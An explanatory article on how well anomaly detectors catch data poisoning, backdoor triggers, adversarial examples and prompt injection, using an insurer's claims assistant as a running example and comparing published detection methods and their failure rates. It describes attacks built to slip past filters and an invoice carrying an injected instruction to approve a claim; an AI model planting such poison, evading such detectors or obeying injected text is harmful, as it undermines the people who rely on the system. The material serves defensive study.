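# Whether security companies' anomaly detectors can catch manipulated inputs to AI systems

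## Manipulated data and how a detector is judged

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The attacker changes the data that goes into the system instead of looking for a bug in the program, as a conventional hacker would, so the program still runs as written. Security companies sell detectors for this kind of tampering. Some inspect a dataset before a developer trains a model on it, and others inspect each input as it arrives. How well a detector works depends on the kind of tampering, how many false alarms its owner will tolerate, and especially how much the attacker knows about it.

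### Where an outsider can tamper

An insurer might build an assistant to handle car claims. The assistant combines an image classifier, which sorts photographs of damage, with a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and here drafts replies to letters. Both need a training set. The photographs come from repair shops and public collections, and the text comes mostly from the web. Web data is easier to tamper with than one might expect, because publishers sometimes distribute a large dataset as a list of web addresses. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there.

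The insurer then fine-tunes the language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as old claims with good replies. Because the set is smaller, a handful of bad examples makes up a larger share of it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists harmful fine-tuning as a separate family of attack, in which a small, carefully chosen dataset weakens a model's safety training or plants malicious behaviour.

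Once the assistant is in service, software fetches policy terms, price lists or web pages and adds them to the language model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can add text to the model's input without logging in to any of the insurer's systems. Claimants also send in letters and photographs, any of which may come from an attacker.

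One attacker can use several of these entry points in turn. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, alters a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it and uses the resulting behaviour to gain further access. Attackers can also tamper with the model file or the training code, which a detector that inspects only data will miss.

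### What attackers do to the data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The simplest example in InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* is labeling cat photographs as dogs in a cat-and-dog classifier's training set. Some attackers want to make the whole model worse, which tends to show up in ordinary accuracy tests, while others want to cause a particular error and leave the model's other behavior unchanged. In clean-label poisoning, a subtler attack, the label is correct and the attacker changes the example itself, often too slightly for a person to notice. Poisoning has happened outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues recount how attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through.

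A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The trigger can also be a phrase. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Wan and colleagues, who added crafted examples to a fine-tuning set and could then steer a language model's predictions whenever the phrase occurred. Accuracy tests do little to reveal backdoors because backdoored models perform well on standard training and validation samples and go wrong only when the trigger is present, as Rao of IBM explains in the US National Academies' workshop record, *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies*.

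An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's training. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs, which made a classifier misread signs that people could still read.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input to replace the instructions of its user or operator. For example, a repair invoice sent to the insurer might contain a sentence telling the assistant to approve the claim. This works because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives in a document or web page, and the victim is then often the person using the system. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user tries to get round the developer's restrictions. *The Attacker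 Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

### Two ways to build a detector

Anomaly detection starts from normal data and needs no examples of attacks. The insurer's engineers would gather photographs they believe are ordinary and convert each one into a representation, the list of numbers that a model's inner layer uses to encode an input. They would then work out how those numbers are distributed for ordinary photographs. If each photograph had a single number *x*, and the ordinary ones had mean μ and standard deviation σ, a simple anomaly score would be |*x* − μ| / σ, the number of standard deviations between *x* and the mean. A high score would raise an alarm.

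An attack classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to tell manipulated inputs from harmless ones. Its score is typically the model's estimate of how likely an input is to be an attack. It works well when new attacks resemble those in the training data, but it can fail badly when they don't. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe one such detector for adversarial examples that succeeded against the attacks its designers had assumed but did poorly when the attacker used an unknown strategy.

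Anomaly detection avoids that dependence but assumes that manipulated data looks unusual, or in the words of Miller and colleagues, that attacked patterns show "detectable atypicality" next to clean ones. This assumption is fairly reasonable, because an attacker has to change something to alter a model's behaviour, and a stronger attack generally means larger alterations or more poisoned examples, both of which are easier to spot. NIST's taxonomy bases the cleaning of training sets on the same premise, that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones.

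The premise can fail in several ways. A typical photograph with the wrong label stands out only if the detector examines the image and label together. Clean-label poison may blend into the training data completely, and InfoQ warns that modern anomaly detection may then fail. If the insurer has no batch of photographs it knows to be clean, poisoned ones also contaminate the detector's model of what is normal. Rao told the workshop that the best detection methods of the time required trusted training data. Genuine claims can also be unusual. One for a vintage car crushed by a tree may be further from the average than any forgery.

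AI security specialists sell detectors of these kinds, as do cloud providers and older network-security firms that have added AI screening. A buyer can install them at several points. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes poisoning defences that remove suspicious samples before training, those that limit the damage during training, and those that examine the finished model or its inputs afterwards, usually with a small clean dataset for comparison. A detector for a deployed language model commonly sits between the user and the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe open and closed products in which a second language model classifies the user's input, the main model's output or both, and they caution that the second model may fail in the same cases as the first. There are also free tools, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which InfoQ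 considers mainly a research tool. InfoQ refers organisations with production systems to AI security companies, though it cites no test in which the paid products did better.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Both designs produce a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Two rates describe the result. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that the detector flags; research papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Suppose the insurer tests a detector on 100 manipulated photographs and 1,000 harmless ones, with these invented results:

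| Threshold | Manipulated, flagged | Manipulated, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 10 | 990 | 60% | 1% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 30 | 970 | 80% | 3% |
| Low | 90 | 10 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. A detection rate therefore means very little on its own, since a detector that flags everything catches 100% of attacks.

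The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Joining the points from the table's three rows with straight lines, and extending them to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot, gives an AUC of about 0.93.

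A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false-alarm rate. A second detector might catch 10, 40 and 95 of the manipulated photographs at the same three false-alarm rates and also have an AUC of about 0.93. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch one attack in ten, while the first detector catches six. More than nine-tenths of the area under both curves comes from false-alarm rates above 10%, and even at 10% an insurer that receives 10,000 honest photographs a day would face 1,000 false alarms a day. The left edge of the curve matters most for a working security system, so the detection rate at a stated low false-alarm rate is more informative than the AUC. Neither figure gives the share of alarms that will be false, which also depends on how rare attacks are.

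An attack succeeds only if it both changes the model's output and gets past the detector, so an alarm on an adversarial example that would not have fooled the model prevents no harm. Miller and colleagues therefore measure attack success by both criteria. They also measure how much accuracy a system loses when its detector rejects harmless inputs.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The 60% in the first row applies only to this detector on those 100 photographs. Other photographs would give a different figure, and an attacker has good reason to look for ones the detector misses. An adaptive attacker knows the detector or can probe it, and shapes the attack to pass it. Nasr and colleagues argue that only tests against such attackers, with ample computing resources, can support a claim of robustness. They criticise the many published evaluations of language-model defences that instead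 reuse a fixed set of old attacks.

How far an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the model. An attacker with full knowledge, called white-box access, has the model's parameters and can calculate how any small change to an input would change the output. An attacker who sees only scores gets a number for each input they submit, and so learns whether an attempt came closer to success. An attacker who sees only decisions gets just the final answer, but even this is often enough against a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques, which rely on querying a model from outside, can evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

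The levels apply to the detector separately from the model behind it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) defines a zero-knowledge attacker who is unaware that a detector exists, a limited-knowledge attacker who knows the detection scheme and training method but lacks the trained detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker who also has the detector's parameters. A product test that uses a stock set of attacks measures success against a zero-knowledge attacker. A product that returns a risk score with every verdict gives score access to all its customers, including any attacker who becomes one.

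Security engineers assume that the attacker knows the design, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the rule to machine learning. A defence may keep some values secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but its designers shouldn't count on hiding the algorithm. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a convincing test must at least give the attacker the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to submit queries. Full knowledge permits the strongest attacks, so according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) it gives the most accurate measure of a defence. A detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less,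 but withstanding the weaker attacker doesn't show that it would withstand the stronger one.

Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may know everything about a classifier, but find it less plausible that the same attacker also knows everything about a detector deployed alongside it. Some field evidence supports this view. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work NIST's taxonomy summarises, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. But because the sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, it would have missed any attack that the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

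The objection is partly valid for commercial products, because outsiders rarely see their parameters. It is much weaker for the decisions-only attacker, because anyone who can use the protected system can usually find out whether an input got through. A result against an attacker with full knowledge is best taken as the detector's worst case, while testing on a fixed set of old attacks gives something close to its best case.

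## Finding poisoned examples in an image classifier's training set

Poisoned images could have come from any of the repair shops and public collections that supply the insurer's damage photographs. Checking the photographs by eye is slow and unreliable. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the altered images that still had correct labels.

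Three older methods use the classifier to find poisoned images. Engineers train a classifier on the suspect data, then pass every training image through it and record the image's representation in one of the last layers. A backdoor works only if the network learns to react strongly to the trigger, so poisoned images should look more unusual in that layer than as raw pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also tried their detector on the raw pixels, where the signal was too weak to find. After identifying the suspicious images, engineers delete them and train a second classifier on the rest.

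### Distance from the class centre

The simplest method is to average the representations of all the images with a given label, measure how far each image's representation is from that average, and remove the farthest few per cent. Before measuring, engineers may rescale each direction by how much the class varies in it, so that a deviation counts for more where ordinary images hardly differ.

This catches isolated outliers, such as a photograph of a cat among the dented doors. It does much worse against a group of images that all deviate moderately in the same way, because ordinary images lie at many different distances from the centre and the group shifts the centre towards itself. Tran and colleagues tested a closely related measure, the length of each representation vector, on 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones, and the two groups overlapped substantially.

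A variant called deep *k*-nearest neighbours flags an image if most of the images closest to it have a different label, without using the centre. When Han and colleagues tested it on training sets with 500 poisoned images each, it found an average of 19 to 219 of them, depending on the attack.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for a second group of images within a class. Suppose an attacker has put stickers on photographs of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network gives those images the same label as real speed-limit signs, but because it has recognised a stop sign with a sticker. That difference should show in the network's activations, the numbers that make up its representation of each image.

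The method takes the last hidden layer's activations for each training image and groups them by label. It then reduces each image's activations to a few numbers, because distances become less informative in very many dimensions. A standard algorithm, *k*-means, divides each class into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

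Since *k*-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, something else has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

- Train a new classifier without the suspect cluster and use it to label the images in that cluster. If it mostly gives them some other class, such as "stop sign", they are probably poison.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. In the experiments clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned class split into a large cluster and a small one.
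- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. A score above about 0.10 to 0.15 suggests poison.

The first test takes a lot of computation because it requires retraining. The second takes little, but it depends on a guess about how much of a class an attacker could have poisoned. An engineer can also average the images in a cluster or lay them out as a mosaic, where stop signs labelled "speed limit" are easy to recognise.

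In experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering separated poisoned examples from clean ones more than 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that it also worked on classes made up of several natural subgroups. They released the method in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so anyone can run it. But their poisoned examples had conspicuous triggers and wrong labels, both of which make a network more likely to represent them differently from clean examples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean representations don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes.

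### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues did find backdoors with single-pixel triggers in CIFAR-10. They looked for the direction in which the class's representations vary most, instead of dividing the class into clusters. The representations form a cloud of points, one per image. If the attacker's images all differ from the clean ones in the same way, they stretch the cloud in that direction.

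Let *r*ᵢ be the representation of image *i*, *m* the mean for its class, and *v* the direction of greatest variance, which a standard matrix calculation (singular value decomposition) provides. The score of image *i* is

((*r*ᵢ − *m*) · *v*)²

The dot product gives the image's position along *v*, measured from the mean. Squaring it gives the same score to images equally far from the mean in either direction along *v*. The method needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned images. It removes one and a half times that bound from each class, starting with the highest-scoring images.

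In the experiments, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked on about 90% of test images with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%. Adding disguised planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value, which measures the cloud's spread along its widest direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second-largest singular value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. After removal and retraining, the new classifier misread triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of that of a classifier trained without poisoned images.

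The method also discards a good deal of clean data. Engineers don't know which class the attacker chose, so they have to remove the same number of images from each of the ten. With a bound of 250, that is 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. Even if the method finds every poisoned image, 3,500 of the removed images are clean, about 7% of the dataset.

### How large the shift must be

A simplified case shows when such a direction is detectable. Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, each represented by 100 numbers, and the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. An attacker poisons a share *e* of the class, which shifts the poisoned examples' representations by a distance *d* in the same direction.

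The poisoned examples shift the mean towards them by *ed*. They therefore lie (1 − *e*)*d* from the new mean, and the clean examples lie *ed* from it on the other side. The extra variance in that direction is the average of the squared distances, *e*(1 − *e*)²*d*² + (1 − *e*)*e*²*d*², which simplifies to *e*(1 − *e*)*d*².

With only 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, chance also makes the cloud wider in some directions than others, even when the data is clean. According to a standard result in random matrix theory, the widest direction is unrelated to the poison unless the extra variance exceeds √(100/1000), or about 0.32. That requires *d* to be greater than about 2.6 with 5% poison, and greater than about 18 with 0.1%, which here is a single example.

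With the same numbers, the spectral method can catch poisoned examples that distance from the centre misses. A clean example in this class lies about 10 from the centre, give or take 0.7. A poisoned example shifted by 2.6 lies about 10.3 away, well within the normal range, but fifty of them shifted together begin to affect the widest direction. A lone example shifted by only 8 would lie almost 13 from the centre, so the simpler method would catch it, while the spectral method would still miss it.

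Passing the minimum doesn't guarantee a good detector. Even if *v* pointed exactly along a shift of 2.6, a threshold at 2.6 would catch only half of the poison and flag about 1% of the clean examples. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate reliably when *d*² is at least 6σ²/*e*, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. In this example, that means a shift of about 11 for 5% poison and 77 for 0.1%. Their condition is stricter because it covers data of almost any shape and because they didn't try to find the smallest constant.

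A larger dataset lowers the minimum shift. With a million examples instead of 1,000, a 0.1% share would need a shift of only about 3.2. But real photographs vary in ways that more data won't average out. If half of the insurer's pictures show cars at night, the widest direction may separate night from day, and the highest scores will go to the darkest and brightest clean images.

### Attacks designed to blend in

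An attacker who expects a filter can aim for a small shift. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks to pass the filters then in common use, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on singular value decomposition. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The figures don't carry over to backdoors in image classifiers, because the attacks targeted simple text models and aimed to reduce overall accuracy. But they showed early on that a filter's success against attackers who ignore it is little evidence that it will stop attackers who plan for it.

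A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described backdoors whose poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers tested spectral signatures on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. They made detection easier by specifying which class to examine and letting the detector pick 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones, so in most pairs the poisoned images were less unusual along the widest direction than the clean images.

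In 2023, Qi and colleagues targeted the assumption behind all these methods, that poisoned and clean images lie apart in the network's representation. According to *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), attacks of this kind make the representations of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones and still succeed. A later comparison included two of these attacks and gives an idea of how much they weaken the older detectors.

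### Detection rates against newer attacks

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *RPP*, running twelve existing methods and one of their own against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Because real collections rarely have equal numbers of every class, they made one class larger than the other nine, by a factor of 2 in one condition and 100 in another. Every attack worked more than 90% of the time before any cleaning.

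Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, was the hardest for the older methods to detect. The attacker computes a trigger without seeing the victim's training set and adds it only to images that already belong to the target class. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates, in per cent, for seven of the thirteen methods.

| Method | Visible patch, 2:1 | Qi's patch attack, 2:1 | Narcissus, 2:1 | Visible patch, 100:1 | Narcissus, 100:1 |
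|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6 / 1.2 | 11.7 / 2.8 | 8.3 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| Activation clustering | 56.1 / 16.1 | 20.7 / 17.3 | 3.6 / 21.6 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Confusion training | 75.1 / 12.6 | 68.7 / 0.6 | 10.6 / 16.3 | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 9.3 |
| ASSET | 53.3 / 31.4 | 32.9 / 36.9 | 89.0 / 6.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.2 / 2.2 |
| TED | 96.2 / 4.8 | 86.0 / 13.6 | 90.3 / 14.0 | 76.9 / 9.3 | 65.5 / 19.5 |
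| IBD-PSC | 95.3 / 6.8 | 85.3 / 9.7 | 90.5 / 22.9 | 85.4 / 12.0 | 61.4 / 29.7 |
| RPP | 96.7 / 3.2 | 87.4 / 4.9 | 95.6 / 16.9 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 67.4 / 18.7 |

Confusion training mixes in randomly mislabelled clean images, so that the network can fit only the poison. ASSET uses optimisation to separate clean data from poisoned data. TED tracks an image through the network's layers, and IBD-PSC checks whether a prediction stays the same when the network's parameters are changed.

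Spectral signatures did no better than guessing against the Narcissus attack, flagging poisoned and clean images at almost the same rate. Activation clustering did worse, flagging clean images at six times the rate of poisoned ones. Qi's patch attack had already cut the detection rate from about 56% to 12% for spectral signatures and to 21% for activation clustering. Several newer methods did much better at 2:1, but none caught 90% of the Narcissus images with a false-alarm rate below 14%.

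At 100:1, nearly every method did worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the methods' reliance on statistics of a whole class or dataset, which the largest class dominates. Their own method scores each image separately. It trains a preliminary classifier on the suspect data, adds random noise to the image a few times and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so an unusually small change is suspicious. They use 100 images known to be clean to set the threshold so that about 5% of such images should fall below it.

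The method comes with a formal guarantee under stated assumptions, but in practice its false-alarm rate at 2:1 ran from 3.2% to 24.7%, depending on the attack. If the insurer had 10,000 photographs, 100 of them poisoned by Narcissus, then at the rates in the table it would find about 96 of the poisoned images and throw away about 1,670 good ones. An owner may accept these losses more readily than false alarms in daily service, because they shrink the training set instead of angering a customer. But Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative calibration images could lead to more false alarms in underrepresented groups, which for the insurer might be vintage cars or unusual kinds of damage.

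Lin and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew the scoring rule. With equal class sizes, the method still detected 99.7% of one attacker's images and 90.0% of the other's. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, the rates fell to 46.5% and 59.7%, with false-alarm rates of 23% and 26%. Neither attacker could tamper with the calibration images, and the researchers don't claim that the method would withstand stronger attackers. They were also comparing their own method with rival methods, which they tuned for uneven classes only if the original designs included such tuning.

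Few published defences have been tested even this thoroughly. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a far larger and more varied set of photographs. Few tests used clean-label attacks, and even fewer assumed an attacker who knew the defence. Less than 5% of the defences, even counting hybrids, operate before training, as a dataset scanner would. The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that the defences performed substantially worse on harder data and against stealthier attacks. A vendor's statement that its scanner uses a published method is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner would work on a customer's photographs.

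### Starting from a few confirmed cases

Han and colleagues studied how much it helps to identify a few poisoned images in advance. Their method, SAGE, is closer to an attack classifier than to an anomaly detector because it uses labelled examples of both clean and poisoned images. The standard version needs only 22 examples, with two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisoned images.

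Twenty-two examples are too few to train a network, so SAGE uses one already trained on a different set of pictures to place similar images near each other. For each remaining image, it averages over the 22 examples, counting poisoned ones as 1 and clean ones as 0, and giving closer ones more weight. It removes the image if the average is 0.5 or more.

The first tests used three clean-label attacks that need no trigger and aim to make the classifier misclassify one particular image. Each training set held 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average in every setting and kept the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. Without a defense, some of the attacks succeeded every time. Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE removed were clean, but these made up only about 0.6% to 1% of the 49,500 clean images. A competing method, EPIC, removed around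 20,000 images when the attack targeted a network trained from scratch, and fewer than 100 of those were poisoned.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poison. Backdoors were also harder to defend against. SAGE cut the success rate of the Narcissus backdoor from 91% to 13%, but one of the three other backdoors still worked 46% of the time after cleaning.

In Han and colleagues' tests, activation clustering did better than SAGE against Narcissus, cutting the attack's success rate to about 4%. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.6% detection rate that Lin and colleagues measured, but the set-ups differ. Han and colleagues used classes of equal size and measured whether the attack still worked, not how many poisoned images were removed. Clustering also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95% to 90%. Deleting a large part of the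 target class could explain both the drop in attack success and the loss of accuracy, but the published removal counts don't include clustering. Clustering had almost no effect on the other three backdoors, leaving success rates of 89% to 94%.

The main practical difficulty is finding the first two poisoned images, since professional inspectors often miss them. Han and colleagues suggest forensic work after an incident, which would suit a company that already knows something is wrong. The method also removed more clean images when the researchers drew its clean examples at random (1,500 to 2,200) than when they used two from every class (around 200). They didn't test what happens if someone certifies a poisoned image as clean, or how well the method works against an attacker who knows about it. They acknowledge that it depends on poisoned images resembling one another, and an attacker could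 try to make them more varied, though this would make the attack somewhat less effective.

### Photographs with captions

The insurer might also train a model on photographs with written descriptions. Li and colleagues' method, TraceGuard, cleans such collections and, unlike the three older methods, doesn't require training a model on the suspect data first. It relies on a pattern that poisoned examples tend to leave across the collection, because a few of them among many clean ones must all push the model the same way.

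TraceGuard uses fixed, publicly available networks to convert each image and caption into a representation. It finds each image's ten nearest neighbours and checks whether their captions resemble that image's caption, then does the same in reverse, starting from each caption. It also counts phrases that recur across the collection and tests whether deleting a phrase would make a caption fit its image's neighbours better. These measurements produce several rankings of suspicious examples. TraceGuard looks for examples near the top of more than one ranking and uses the agreement between rankings to decide how many to remove, so engineers don't have to guess what share of the data is poisoned.

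Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard had an average detection rate of 98.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The best competing filter averaged 46.9% detection and 23.0% false alarms. TraceGuard's detection rate never fell below 90%, but that didn't always stop the attack. In one set-up it found 91% of the poison, yet the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, slightly more than the 93.1% before cleaning. In a separate check on the same attack, removing all the poison cut the success rate to under 2%, so the small amount TraceGuard missed was enough for the attack to work.

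Li and colleagues also report where the method fails. When they varied the share of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed it at all four levels tested below 5%. Web-scale poisoning could involve far smaller shares. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of unpoisoned collections from a single source and 20% of a mixed one, so a removal doesn't show that an attack took place. An attacker who knew the method and adapted the wording of the poisoned texts cut the detection rate for one backdoor to 13%, and about 16% of triggered inputs then succeeded, compared with under 2% without the adaptation. Another attacker cut detection to 1%, but this weakened the attack so much that it succeeded only 8% of the time even with no defence.

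### Detectors from factory inspection

Manufacturers use anomaly detection to find scratches and missing parts in photographs of their products. A security company might hope to reuse such a detector to find suspicious patches in training images. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues tested this idea at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, for military object detectors, which locate and label every vehicle or other object in a picture.

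Four inspection methods were tested on photographs with a small colourful patch blended in. On MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, three of them had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The fourth, PaDiM, scored 0.64 on MS COCO, 0.56 on another collection of everyday scenes and 0.54 on a set of military and civilian vehicles.

The researchers' explanation is that factory pictures of one product are nearly identical, so a detector can store a modest number of normal examples and compare each new picture with them. Street scenes and landscapes are too varied for that. The researchers could reproduce the published results of one method, PatchCore, on factory images, but it did no better than chance on street scenes and landscapes. Memory limits may have contributed, since the researchers could give PatchCore only 5% of the MS COCO training images and PaDiM 10%.

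Their own detector, AutoDetect, also uses anomaly detection but models normal pictures differently. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary pictures and rebuild them. The network should do a poor job of rebuilding a patch unlike anything in those pictures. AutoDetect divides each picture into small squares, averages the rebuilding error in each square and uses the highest average as the score. It reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97 on the three collections, even though the autoencoder had learned only from MS COCO. It needed some clean pictures from each collection to set the normal range, but 99 were enough for the vehicle set.

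So anomaly detection can transfer to poisoned photographs if its model of normal data can handle their variety. The test conditions were favourable, because half of the test pictures contained a patch and the squares were the same size as the patch, 25 pixels across. With a 15-pixel patch, the AUC on MS COCO fell to 0.53. Matching the squares to the smaller patch brought it back up to 0.83, but an engineer would have to know the patch size in advance. At 10 pixels, even matching squares gave only 0.63. One patch, a picture of a banana with a white border, was harder to detect than the others, which had stronger contrast. The study didn't test patches chosen to evade the detector.

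## Screening text before a language model learns from it or retrieves it

An attacker could plant text in the web pages the insurer's language model learned from, the old claims used to fine-tune it, or the documents it retrieves. Unlike the three older image methods, most text filters can score a document before any training.

### Perplexity and word counts

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model moves through the text from left to right and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ,

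perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text has a low perplexity, and a string of random words has a very high one.

A perplexity filter should catch poisoned text that contains gibberish or that a program has optimised token by token without regard for grammar. It can't catch fluent falsehoods, such as a price list with the wrong prices. It will also flag harmless text that is hard to predict, such as a column of part numbers.

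Engineers set the threshold by measuring documents they trust. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), a study of poisoned retrieval stores, measured Wikipedia passages using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their average perplexity was 28.4, and 95% scored below 48.6. A threshold of 50 would therefore flag slightly under 5% of similar harmless passages. The insurer would need to set a separate threshold for its invoices.

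Because perplexity is an average, a short trigger barely changes the perplexity of a long document. If a 500-token letter has a perplexity of 28 and someone adds five tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the letter's perplexity rises only to about 30.

Counting words across the whole collection can help find backdoor triggers. A strange word that appears in hundreds of training examples but almost never in a reference collection is a good candidate. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a word-frequency filter on a published backdoor attack that inserts a made-up word. The filter flagged every poisoned example and none of the clean ones.

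### Embeddings and outlier models

An embedding is a representation of a whole text, produced by a model that has learned to place texts with similar meanings near one another. The simplest filter measures a new document's distance from the average of trusted ones, as with images. The Mahalanobis distance does this with the directions rescaled:

distance = √((*r* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*r* − *m*))

Here *r* is the document's embedding, *m* is the average, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the trusted embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations are related. If each document is represented by a single number, the formula reduces to |*x* − μ| / σ, the score introduced earlier for photographs.

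This kind of filter should catch documents on the wrong subject, such as an advertisement among repair invoices. But embeddings reflect a text's subject far more than its truth, so a forged price list will have an embedding close to that of the genuine one. Poisoned documents aimed at a retrieval store have to be roughly on topic anyway, because the search software commonly picks documents whose embeddings are close to that of the user's question.

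Outlier models describe normal text in more detail than a single average. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the embeddings at random and flags texts that end up alone after only a few splits. Context Vector Data Description (CVDD) learns several typical patterns of wording and measures how far a text is from them. DATE trains a network on exercises made from the text itself, such as spotting replaced words, and flags texts on which the network does badly. When a collection covers several subjects, a single average can miss oddly worded examples that these models should catch.

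### A language model as judge

A developer can also use a language model to check whether each example belongs in the collection. The model should catch poisoned examples whose content is visibly wrong, such as a sample reply that approves an obviously forged claim. It doesn't need a statistical pattern across many examples, and the developer can describe a suspected attack to it in plain words.

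This works well on several known attacks. When Draganov and colleagues gave judges a full description of the attack, the judges caught every poisoned example in four test datasets, with almost no false alarms. Word counts had caught none of the poisoned examples in one of those datasets.

A language model that screens text may itself have been trained on poisoned data. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small language models to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. The training set included malicious alerts from one user, falsely labelled benign. Both models then dismissed every malicious test alert from that user.

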